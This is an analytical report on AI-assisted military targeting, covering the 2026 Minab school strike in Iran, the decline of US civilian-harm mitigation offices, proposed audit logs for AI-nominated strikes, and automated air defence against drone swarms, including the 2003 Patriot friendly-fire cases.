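Supporters of using software's estimates of civilian harm in proportionality judgments point out that commanders have to form some expectation of civilian deaths anyway. A colleague can challenge an explicit estimate, and investigators can later compare it with what happened.

Critics object that military advantage has no unit that can be compared with civilian deaths. Nobody has a formula for how many civilian lives a radar is worth. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. Critics fear that displaying a casualty estimate will hide this disagreement, and that officers will start to treat any strike with an estimate below a certain figure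 as allowed.

Past practice gives some support to that fear. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The general who ran the air campaign later said that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. Still, the figure of 30 only determined who had to judge whether a strike was proportionate. In Gaza, Abraham's sources alleged that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom Lavender had marked. That would be worse, because a preset number would have replaced the judgment. The army denies using Lavender that way and says it assesses proportionality strike by strike.

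A single number can also mislead because it averages different outcomes. Suppose a building has a 90 percent chance of being empty and a 10 percent chance of holding 40 people. The expected toll is four deaths, but the possible outcomes are zero and 40. A commander who sees both possibilities might wait until someone has checked the building.

Averaging is most dangerous when the doubt is about what the target is. Suppose planners think there is a 2 percent chance that a naval building is now a school with 150 people inside. Multiplying the two gives three expected deaths. Planners shouldn't put that figure into a proportionality calculation, even though it might look acceptable for a valuable base. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that a building is civilian, but if somebody can resolve the doubt, they should. Software could support that by displaying a range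 of outcomes and the age of the evidence, without a score for military advantage or a verdict on the strike.

### From naval building to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the Minab building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 the building had its own entrance and a fence separating it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) dates the end of the building work to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had a years-long online presence, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

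The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still classified the building as part of the base. In 2019 an analyst noticed the alterations and logged remarks about them, but in a tool not connected to the main database used for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but none updated the entry.

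Most of what is known about the days before the strike comes from officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to reporters. They told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on the target list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is not clear why.

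Three sources gave CNN a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, but officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions about this.

Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the old DIA data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. The public record does not show which officers reviewed the Minab file or for how long. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. US doctrine also includes optional target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence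 behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether it took place.

The missiles hit between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that a Tomahawk hit the lower floor, children moved upstairs, and a second strike hit the upper floor after a brief interval. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or a blast from next door. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. Just Security had earlier reported that three missiles hit the school and that the principal phoned parents after the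 first one to have them collect their children.

### Official findings, anonymous accounts and the death toll

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon says only that it is still investigating. Reports of compressed planning, reliance on Maven and ignored warnings all come from anonymous sources. Several of them took part directly in the investigation, so their accounts deserve a good deal of weight, but readers can't check them against documents.

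The UN mission published its findings under its own name on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's statement that credible civil society groups also saw failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, as the most likely explanation. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, the mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim needs confirmation because the other accounts describe a fixed target from an old list.

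Death tolls differ, partly because sources count different groups of people:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- The UN mission counted at least 156 dead, as YAC News reports.
- The UN human rights chief, in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), cited a reported 168, among them pupils, teachers and school staff.
- Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to The New Arab.
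- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

The figure of 168 appears once as a total that includes adults and once as a count of children alone, so somebody may have misread one as the other. The lower counts are safer to use.

Two US reviews of the strike are unfinished. The first is the routine damage assessment that follows a strike. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet relays CNN, says that the first two phases confirmed US responsibility within a week, but that the Pentagon never authorised the third, which would have identified the causes. The second is a separate investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told the Los Angeles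 Times that investigators had nearly finished it months before September.

As of early December, there is no confirmed public release of the results. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give that committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Because the House deadline starts only at completion, the Pentagon could delay the report by saying that the investigation continues.

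Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it a violation of the laws of war and rejects the idea that it was a "blameless mistake". Just Security agrees that it was probably a violation, but argues that a database error does not meet the intent and knowledge requirements for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. It sees a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic. The UN mission relied on recklessness, meaning that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, also argues that a reckless attack may be criminal. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that gross failures to verify can be evidence of recklessness.

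CNN's report about the warnings matters a lot for this dispute because an officer who dismisses a warning that a record is old knows that the record might be wrong. Dismissing the warning is much closer to recklessness than never having received one, though it is still different from knowing that the building is a school.

### Human error, AI-driven tempo or both

Albergotti's sources, who include former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame human error. They say that the Minab compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts had missed visible changes and public information, or had failed to add them to the database. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare far more images and records than a person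 can.

The timeline supports those who blame outdated data rather than AI for the strike. The entry was already wrong about ten years before the war, and the Belgrade bombing shows that an old address can get people killed even when no AI is involved. Nobody has reported that a model misidentified the school or generated a false reason to attack it.

But the entry had been wrong for all those years without leading to any deaths, so an explanation also has to account for why nobody caught the error in February 2026. Officials cited by the Los Angeles Times blame the compressed schedule and too much reliance on Maven. Just Security suggests that the software may have made an old classification appear more analytically sound than it was. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.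 These accounts could all be true, because software can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it does more.

The rush also had a political cause. The administration demanded the opening assault, and a government could have demanded it without Maven. The software made a first day of 1,000 targets feasible for the available staff. However, the IRGC's navy was a priority, so the Minab compound might have been on even a much shorter list.

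The evidence so far suggests that the disaster would not have happened without the old record, and that haste removed chances to catch the error. How much of the haste came from AI is unknown. Investigators could settle much of this by releasing a few records.

| Evidence | Would point to database error | Would point to AI-driven tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Log of re-verification warnings | No warning appeared for the Minab entry | Staff dismissed it in seconds, along with hundreds of others |
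| Time that reviewers spent on the file | About as long as in earlier campaigns | Far less than in earlier campaigns |
| History of the site in Maven | Planners had chosen it before it entered Maven | It joined the first day's list because Maven ranked it highly |
| A re-check of the other first-day targets | Errors are as common in targets approved years ago | Errors are concentrated in targets finalised in the last days |

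The first row would also clear up a contradiction. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale data, but CNN's sources say warnings existed and officials ignored them. Two possible explanations call for different fixes. The warnings may have appeared in a different program, which the people working in Maven never opened, or so many entries may have triggered a warning that staff stopped reading them.

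### Which safeguard could have stopped the strike

Each target record would have a **data expiry date**, after which software would block any nomination based on it until somebody verified the target again. The reported warnings were weaker because officials could proceed despite them. A block would have held back the Minab nomination, and analysts who then opened a recent image would very likely have seen a playground.

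The block has to depend on the age of the evidence rather than the date of the last review, because an analyst could renew an old entry just by opening it and clicking "confirm". Analysts had reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The expiry date should also vary with the target. A record of an underground bunker may stay accurate for years, while one for an ordinary building beside a residential street could be out of date within months.

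Rechecking expired targets could take little time compared with the long military build-up before the war, though commanders will object that a block could hold up an entire campaign. Many targets could need checking, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. But if 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had expired and each new check took half an hour, the work would take 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 analysts. Emergencies would still need an override. A named commander should have to use it for one target at a time and give a written reason, because letting one click override the whole list would turn the block back into a warning.

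Commercial satellites had photographed the school, which seems a good reason to require fresh imagery. But The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the builders had finished the walls and after the image with the football pitch. If the report is right, even the old pictures may have shown a school, depending on how sharp they were and how much of the site they covered. Somebody would still have had to examine them to check what the building was used for.

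Software could help a great deal here. Albergotti reports that reviewers could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed an anomaly. Running the comparison on every fixed target would be better, because reviewers who have noticed nothing need it most. If it raised false alarms for 10 percent of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 100 extra files to check. Targeting experts have also suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies, which is so far the only public evidence of how well they work.

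Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have made the 2019 remarks available to the people who chose the target, but they might not have read them. A remark at the bottom of a long file is easy to miss on a rushed evening, and staff had reportedly ignored more prominent warnings. The link would have been more effective if a remark about a change of use had automatically suspended the target until another analyst resolved the conflict. Linking also helps only when someone has noticed the change, as happened with Minab but probably not with many other outdated entries.

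A slower first day would have given each reviewer more time per target, and might have given specialists in civilian harm a chance to see the file, which none of them did before the strike. The school was a fixed building, so planners would have lost little by leaving it for a week. They could have struck the rest of the base on the first day and waited to strike any structure whose use they had not confirmed.

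But extra time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to check information outside the file. Of the four changes, a slower pace is the least certain to have worked alone, though it would make the other three easier.

The duty to cancel still applied after the first missile hit, and cancelling the second might have saved some of the children. It is not public whether anyone at Central Command could see the damage, or whether the crew had launched both missiles on fixed courses before either arrived. Newer Tomahawks can accept a new target in flight, but an operator needs a reason to send one, and the people who knew that morning that a school had been hit were inside it, phoning parents.

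## Civilian-harm offices, records and investigations

None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm saw the Minab file before the strike. In 2022 the department had promised to put such specialists in its combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, and to support them with a research centre and a shared database. By the time the war began, much of that system had lost its staff or funding.

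### The plan of 2022

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) drew on nine earlier studies of civilian harm in US operations. It listed 133 actions for the department to finish by the end of September 2025.

Suppose a bomb hits a house and a local hospital reports five deaths. Under the plan, a civilian harm assessment cell at the command compares the report with strike logs and video, then judges whether US forces more likely than not caused the deaths. If the facts remain unclear, or somebody may have broken the rules, the commander can order a fuller investigation. The command also decides how to respond to the family, for instance with an acknowledgement, condolences or a payment. The cell records all of this on a data platform that every command shares, and analysts look for patterns in it. If crews in Africa and the Middle East keep mistaking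 the same kind of water tank for a launcher, the analysts should notice so that the training can be changed.

Before a strike, civilian environment teams would tell commanders where people live and which roads, clinics and power lines they depend on, and red teams would look for innocent explanations of evidence that seems to show a target.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence connects these parts by training staff, analysing the data and checking whether commands still follow old lessons. Under the plan, it would start with about 30 staff and was expected to need 50 to 70. According to The Intercept (2026), it had 40 civilian staff at one point and had given basic training to 212 people from the commands, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. A defence official said it was just "hitting its stride" in late 2024.

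According to a footnote in the plan, the law of war requires none of these actions. A later defence secretary could therefore drop most of them. But Congress has required the department by law to operate the Center and to have and comply with a policy on civilian casualties. The current policy is Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023).

### What the inspector general found

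The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, completed a review of the plan on 13 May 2026. Until February 2025, work on the plan was behind schedule but progressing. The inspector general rated seven of the 11 objectives as mostly complete in the review's main text, but six in its appendix, and the rest as partly complete. At least 14 Pentagon organisations had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials in charge of the plan did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

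The committee did not meet again after that month. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating the Center or cutting it heavily. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as though he had. The Army halted all its work on the plan and stopped paying for the data platform and for red-team instructors. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, and many commands moved staff to other jobs. The Center lost its leaders and many of its staff. By the end of September 2025, none of the 11 objectives was complete.

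New funding alone would not bring the data platform back quickly. The Army had finished three of five trial versions and planned a first release for 1 October 2025, but users who tested the platform found it unusable. Its designers meant it to serve three of the nine purposes Congress gave the Center.

The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure that the department obeys both laws. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, "partially" agreed in December 2025 but saw no need for one. He argued that the department already complied because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He expected a review of the Center to finish by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the named official to oversee compliance with a working policy.

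The inspector general separately recommended that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, give the commands sample guidance and training. The Joint Staff said it already shared such material and could not safely speed up its process for learning lessons. The inspector general classed both recommendations as unresolved. The Joint Staff also said the department was meeting its legal duties, although its own officials had warned that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian deaths, failed strikes and longer wars.

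Critics thought the review too mild. It says only that the department "may not comply" with its policy, but Just Security concludes from the same findings that the department is violating both the policy and federal law. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). The Intercept (2026) also reports that in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats told Hegseth in a letter that his cuts had left the department unable to obey the law.

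The inspector general's staff finished their work in September 2025, so the review can't show whether the cuts contributed to any death in Iran. But the week it was released, the top US commander in the war said he had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The platform would have given staff one place to collect those reports and compare them with strike data, though it could not have verified them by itself.

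### A strike in Iraq that the military cannot classify

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that computer vision had helped find the targets. She told Bloomberg (2024) that AI did not verify targets and that a person checked every step.

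The US military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. His brother says the family received no payment. Airwars and The Independent asked the military whether AI had played a part. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

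Both statements could be true if nobody recorded which targets the software had found, in which case the lack of any indication offers no reassurance. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says none explored the technology behind the choice of target.

This is also a problem for supporters of AI. To show that AI spares civilians, they have to compare mistaken strikes with and without it, so they need to know which strikes used it.

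### What a useful record would contain

The inspector general found that the Joint Staff had never given assessment cells a standard list of questions. A reasonable list for an AI-assisted strike would follow from the six entries below, which are a proposal and not an existing military standard.

| Entry | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of every model involved, with its settings |
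| Inputs | Each image, message or database record, with the date of the underlying evidence |
| Recommendation | The proposed target, the confidence score and any warnings |
| Review | What appeared on the reviewer's screen, what they opened and for how long |
| Changes | Any edit to the target, weapon or timing, and who made it |
| Outcome | What the weapon hit, who died, and any later reports from residents |

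The software can fill in the first five entries automatically. People have to enter the outcome and may have to correct it months later. The force should also record nominations that officers rejected, because otherwise it can't tell how often review works.

Suppose an AI-DSS nominates a workshop as a suspected enemy drone assembly site. An officer approves the strike, which kills nine carpenters. Investigators first rerun the stored model on the stored inputs, then change one thing at a time.

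Investigators might find that the photograph was taken that morning and clearly shows stacks of table legs. Three analysts who see it without the model's label all recognise furniture, but the model identifies the table legs as drone wings. The previous version, which the force replaced two days earlier, doesn't make this error. In that case, the new model is at fault, and the force should withdraw it and recheck every pending target it has nominated.

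Suppose instead that there was no recent photograph and the model relied on a business register, which still listed a drone manufacturer that had moved out three years earlier. When the investigators enter the current tenant, the score drops from 88 to 9 percent. Because the data is at fault, replacing the model would not help, and the force should look for other nominations that depend on the same register.

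The model and the data may both have worked. For example, a new photograph might have reduced the score to 35 percent and triggered a warning in the software, but the log shows that the officer kept the file open for six seconds, didn't look at the photograph and approved the strike. The officer appears to be at fault, but much of the blame belongs to the commander if the commander had ordered the officer to clear 70 other waiting nominations within the hour.

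Without the log, all three strikes would look the same afterwards, because each would leave only a destroyed workshop and an officer's approval. Real cases will often combine several faults. Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI for the Minab strike, and with a record like this, someone outside the Pentagon's chain of command could test that claim.

Rerunning a nomination is harder when it involved a language model, because the same input can produce different answers. The record therefore has to include the original output, and investigators may need to repeat the run many times. They also need access to the model that was used. The Pentagon has since moved away from Claude, so rerunning a nomination from March that used it would now require a preserved copy. Supplier contracts should guarantee that such a copy is available.

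### British and Israeli practice

Britain's armed forces keep no central register of civilian harm or allegations of it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), which summarises an independent consultant's work. Specialists compare allegations with strike records and dismiss most of them for lack of evidence or because British forces were not operating in the area. Nobody systematically records the allegations, the reasons for dismissing them or any lessons. Targeting policy sets no procedure for investigations, and the rules on redress are out of date.

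The consultant praised Britain's efforts to prevent harm, which include long surveillance before a strike, cautious damage estimates and mandatory legal and policy advice. Many officials believed the absence of credible allegations showed these efforts work. They may be right, but their organisation is badly placed to draw that conclusion because it doesn't keep a list of allegations.

Britain has acknowledged killing one civilian in ten years of bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Airwars asked for the documents on that case and took the Ministry of Defence to a tribunal. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that the judges ruled for the ministry but criticised "the absence of any published procedure at all". According to the London Review of Books, a ministry official who oversaw the strikes told the tribunal that he did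 not know what standard of proof the military used to decide whether it had killed a civilian.

The consultant recommended a formal investigation procedure and a system for tracking allegations, and in April officials were preparing advice for ministers. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights says the ministry will not publish the full study. The centre thinks the lack of a unified policy may breach Britain's international commitments. In November, Overton (2026) was still criticising the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm, and now also for its plans for autonomous targeting. According to an Airwars monitoring project, the Netherlands has made major improvements to its own system.

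Israel has published an outline of its procedure. A fact-finding body in the army's General Staff, outside the chain of command that carried out the attack, collects evidence about exceptional incidents and passes it to the military advocate general, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Israeli human rights groups complain that very few cases lead to charges. The focus on crimes is also a problem for AI-assisted strikes, because a prosecutor can properly close a case after finding an honest mistake, even if a bad score from the software caused the mistake and the software may soon repeat it.

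### Can an investigation change targeting within days?

A military can investigate civilian harm quickly when the pressure is great enough. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza, most of them foreigners. Four days later, the army published its findings and dismissed two officers.

US inquiries have usually been slower. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Pentagon took 19 days to admit that it had killed civilians. In May 2023, a US strike in Syria killed a man whom the military had mistaken for an al-Qaeda leader. Central Command waited at least two weeks to open even a preliminary inquiry, according to lawmakers cited by 3 News Now. The inquiry found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief. Learning this early would have been useful, because at the average pace of the Iran campaign,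 US forces would have struck about 4,760 more targets in those two weeks.

The Pentagon presented the 2022 plan as suitable for high-intensity war as well as counterterrorism. Its officials knew that this needed work, since they requested the study *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). The British consultant had similar doubts about Britain's methods, which depend on scarce specialists and long surveillance.

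A full investigation, with interviews and legal findings, will probably never influence a campaign that lasts 38 days, but a narrower check that doesn't need to establish who was to blame could. On the first day, staff would preserve the log and compare the target file with what the weapon hit. On the second, they would rerun the model and search for pending nominations that share the suspect model version or data source. An authorized officer would suspend those nominations until someone had rechecked them.

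After the Minab strike, the Pentagon never authorised the part of its assessment that would have identified the causes. Thousands more strikes followed, and a search for other targets with equally old evidence might have found more errors beforehand, though nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many there were.

Such checks need staff. If one in twenty of 340 daily strikes produced a credible report of civilian harm, a command would have 17 new cases a day. At 12 hours of work per case, it would need about 26 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a modest number for a headquarters running a war, but more than half of the 40 people the Center once had for all its work. Bryant, a former official, told The Intercept that the remaining staff have little view of operations and that most of their work is "being thrown into the wind".

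### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Under international law, commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so if the reviewer acted in good faith, there may be no crime to hold the commander responsible for, even if the commander allowed only eight seconds for each decision.

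The difficulty of proving intent is older than AI. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody, because it concluded they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Geographical Imaginations' *War crimes* discusses a proposal to make recklessly attacking civilians a separate war crime, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

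AI makes it harder to decide what counts as reckless. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australian doctrine doesn't settle which standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to authorise a recommendation from a coalition partner's AI and may not know how that system was tested.

It would be fair to hold people responsible for the choices they controlled. Reviewers would answer for ignoring a warning they had time to read. Commanders would answer for the score threshold, the number of reviewers and the daily target quota, so the log should include those decisions too. Time pressure is a poor defence for a commander who chose to create it, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions.

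### Secrecy, workload and legal exposure

Military officials can reasonably object that detailed records would help an enemy. An enemy who learned from a file that a model relies on truck movements at night could drive by day instead. But an inspector general, a cleared investigator or a congressional committee can read the file without anyone publishing it. The British tribunal's ruling suggests that a government could sensibly withhold records of individual strikes but publish its procedure. The judges let the ministry withhold its documents on one strike, but still thought that the absence of a published procedure could damage public confidence. A government could also publish yearly totals of AI-assisted strikes and confirmed errors without revealing much about its methods.

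Workload is a weaker objection to the logs than to the investigations. Software that already displays the evidence can record what it displayed, so officers shouldn't have to type any of it. Finding out what happened on the ground takes more work, particularly in enemy territory. Residents' videos, hospital lists and satellite images help, but some cases will stay unresolved. The incident repository the Senate committee has proposed would be of little use if commands had no such records to put in it.

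Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer because the log could change how officers behave. If opening a warning proves that an officer knew about a risk, the officer is safer leaving it unopened. Officers might also reject good targets to protect themselves, or settle difficult questions by phone to keep them out of the file.

Officers would no longer benefit from avoiding warnings if the system recorded each one that appeared on the screen, whether or not they opened it. The way US forces investigate military aircraft crashes suggests a partial solution to the other problems. They run a safety investigation, whose confidential interviews cannot be used to punish the crew, and a separate inquiry into legal responsibility. A similar split would let an officer admit to having skipped the photograph, so that the force could fix the screen or the workload that week. Prosecutors would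 still need access to the raw log, or the arrangement would become a way to hide crimes. The log would also protect careful officers, who could show that the file was open for ten minutes and that nothing in it suggested a workshop full of carpenters.

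## Automated defence against mass drone attacks

Most of the checks described so far require a force to delay an attack for at least a few minutes while somebody looks at the evidence. A crew defending a base against a hundred drones often can't wait that long, so it has the strongest case for letting a system fire without a person approving each shot.

With supervised autonomy, the system fires automatically while the crew watches the tracks (the system's running record of each object in the air). An advance authorisation might cover any low, slow-flying object that enters a particular sector from the north between midnight and 4 a.m. A force can also combine the two.

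According to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the US Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and was one of the first American weapons to use lethal autonomy in combat. Directive 3000.09 makes an exception for this kind of defence. Developers don't need the usual senior approvals for a supervised system that protects a crewed base or ship from attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, if it targets objects and not people.

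### The argument for automatic fire

Supporters argue that time is short, that the targets are uncrewed and that delay costs lives.

They are clearly right about time. In Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases*, Christopher Pernin, a researcher at the RAND think tank, says defenders would have 67 seconds to find out whether a drone flying down the Potomac towards the Pentagon had permission to be there. The harm from delay is also real. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reports that an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at an operations centre in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. In June 2025 Ukraine used more than 100 small drones to destroy between 20 and 40 Russian warplanes on five airbases.

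The claim that the targets are uncrewed is harder to rely on, because a person or a system has to establish it for each track. If a track identified as a drone is actually an airliner, shooting it down kills the people aboard. In three of the accidents described below, the defenders or their software had classed a crewed aircraft as a missile.

The risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft depends on what else is flying. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, so its air-defence crews mainly have to avoid hitting their own side's aircraft. Crews in the Gulf defend cities with some of the world's busiest airports, so they also have to avoid hitting airliners.

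### When a raid has more drones than operators can handle

If a defence has *c* consoles, a raid lasts *T* seconds and an operator needs *s* seconds for each decision, operators can authorise at most *cT*/*s* engagements. These inputs are illustrative.

Operators at four consoles who take 30 seconds per decision can authorise 80 engagements in 600 seconds. If 100 drones attack in that time, the operators will not get to 20 of them. A fifth console would cover the remaining 20, but only if the drones arrived evenly. If all 100 came within 300 seconds, four consoles could handle just 40. An attacker can probably add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add trained crews.

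Under human approval, the 20 undecided drones fly on to their targets, whereas under supervised autonomy the system shoots at them unless somebody stops it. The supervisors don't have time to check everything either, since four people watching 100 tracks for 600 seconds have an average of 24 seconds for each. In practice, the two arrangements therefore differ in what happens to a track that nobody has properly checked.

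Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked track is a friendly or civilian aircraft. If shooting down such an aircraft kills *F* people on average, and letting a drone through kills *D*, firing reduces the expected number of deaths when

*pF* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose half the drones that get through each kill one person, so *D* is 0.5. If the only other aircraft in the sector are two-seat fighters, firing saves lives as long as *p* is below 20 percent. If they are airliners with 100 people aboard, *p* has to be below about 0.5 percent. This difference explains why the same automatic mode could be sensible over a front line and reckless beside an airport. The calculation isn't a legal test, and it leaves out what the drones might destroy, which a commander would also care about.

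Advance authorisation for a whole sector removes the limit of 80 because operators no longer have to decide on each track. It also applies any mistake in the criteria to every track in the sector. Many air defences use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar site sends a coded question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it automatically. If the system may shoot at anything that doesn't answer, and someone has loaded the wrong codes, five friendly jets returning through the sector will all look hostile.

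A supervisor can limit the damage by stopping the system quickly. If the system fires a missile every ten seconds, two more will launch if the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice the error and react, and 30 more if the supervisor takes five minutes.

A force can also use automatic fire to give operators more time for doubtful cases. Suppose 70 of the 100 tracks are low and slow, come from enemy territory and stay well away from any air corridor. If the system engages those by itself, the operators have 80 seconds for each of the other 30. This is probably the best use of advance authorisation, but it works only if the criteria for selecting the 70 are sound.

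### Patriot in 2003: a wrong symbol and one minute

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The better documented case is a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They had about one minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

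Several failures led to that minute. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The board of inquiry thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

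A person formally authorised this shot, but the crew, like the officer with eight seconds, had a conclusion on a screen and little to check it against. Switching the Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not have supplied the missing code or radio link.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the defenders mistook for an attacking ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't explain how the crew reached their decision on the F/A-18 or how long they had.

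The board did explain why such errors were likely. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which matches two of eleven engagements (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft). As with the few launchers among thousands of trucks, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate produced a large share of wrong shots.

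The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and recommended more control by operators, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft. It still accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. Operators would also need the skill to use the extra control. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill in tracking other air traffic.

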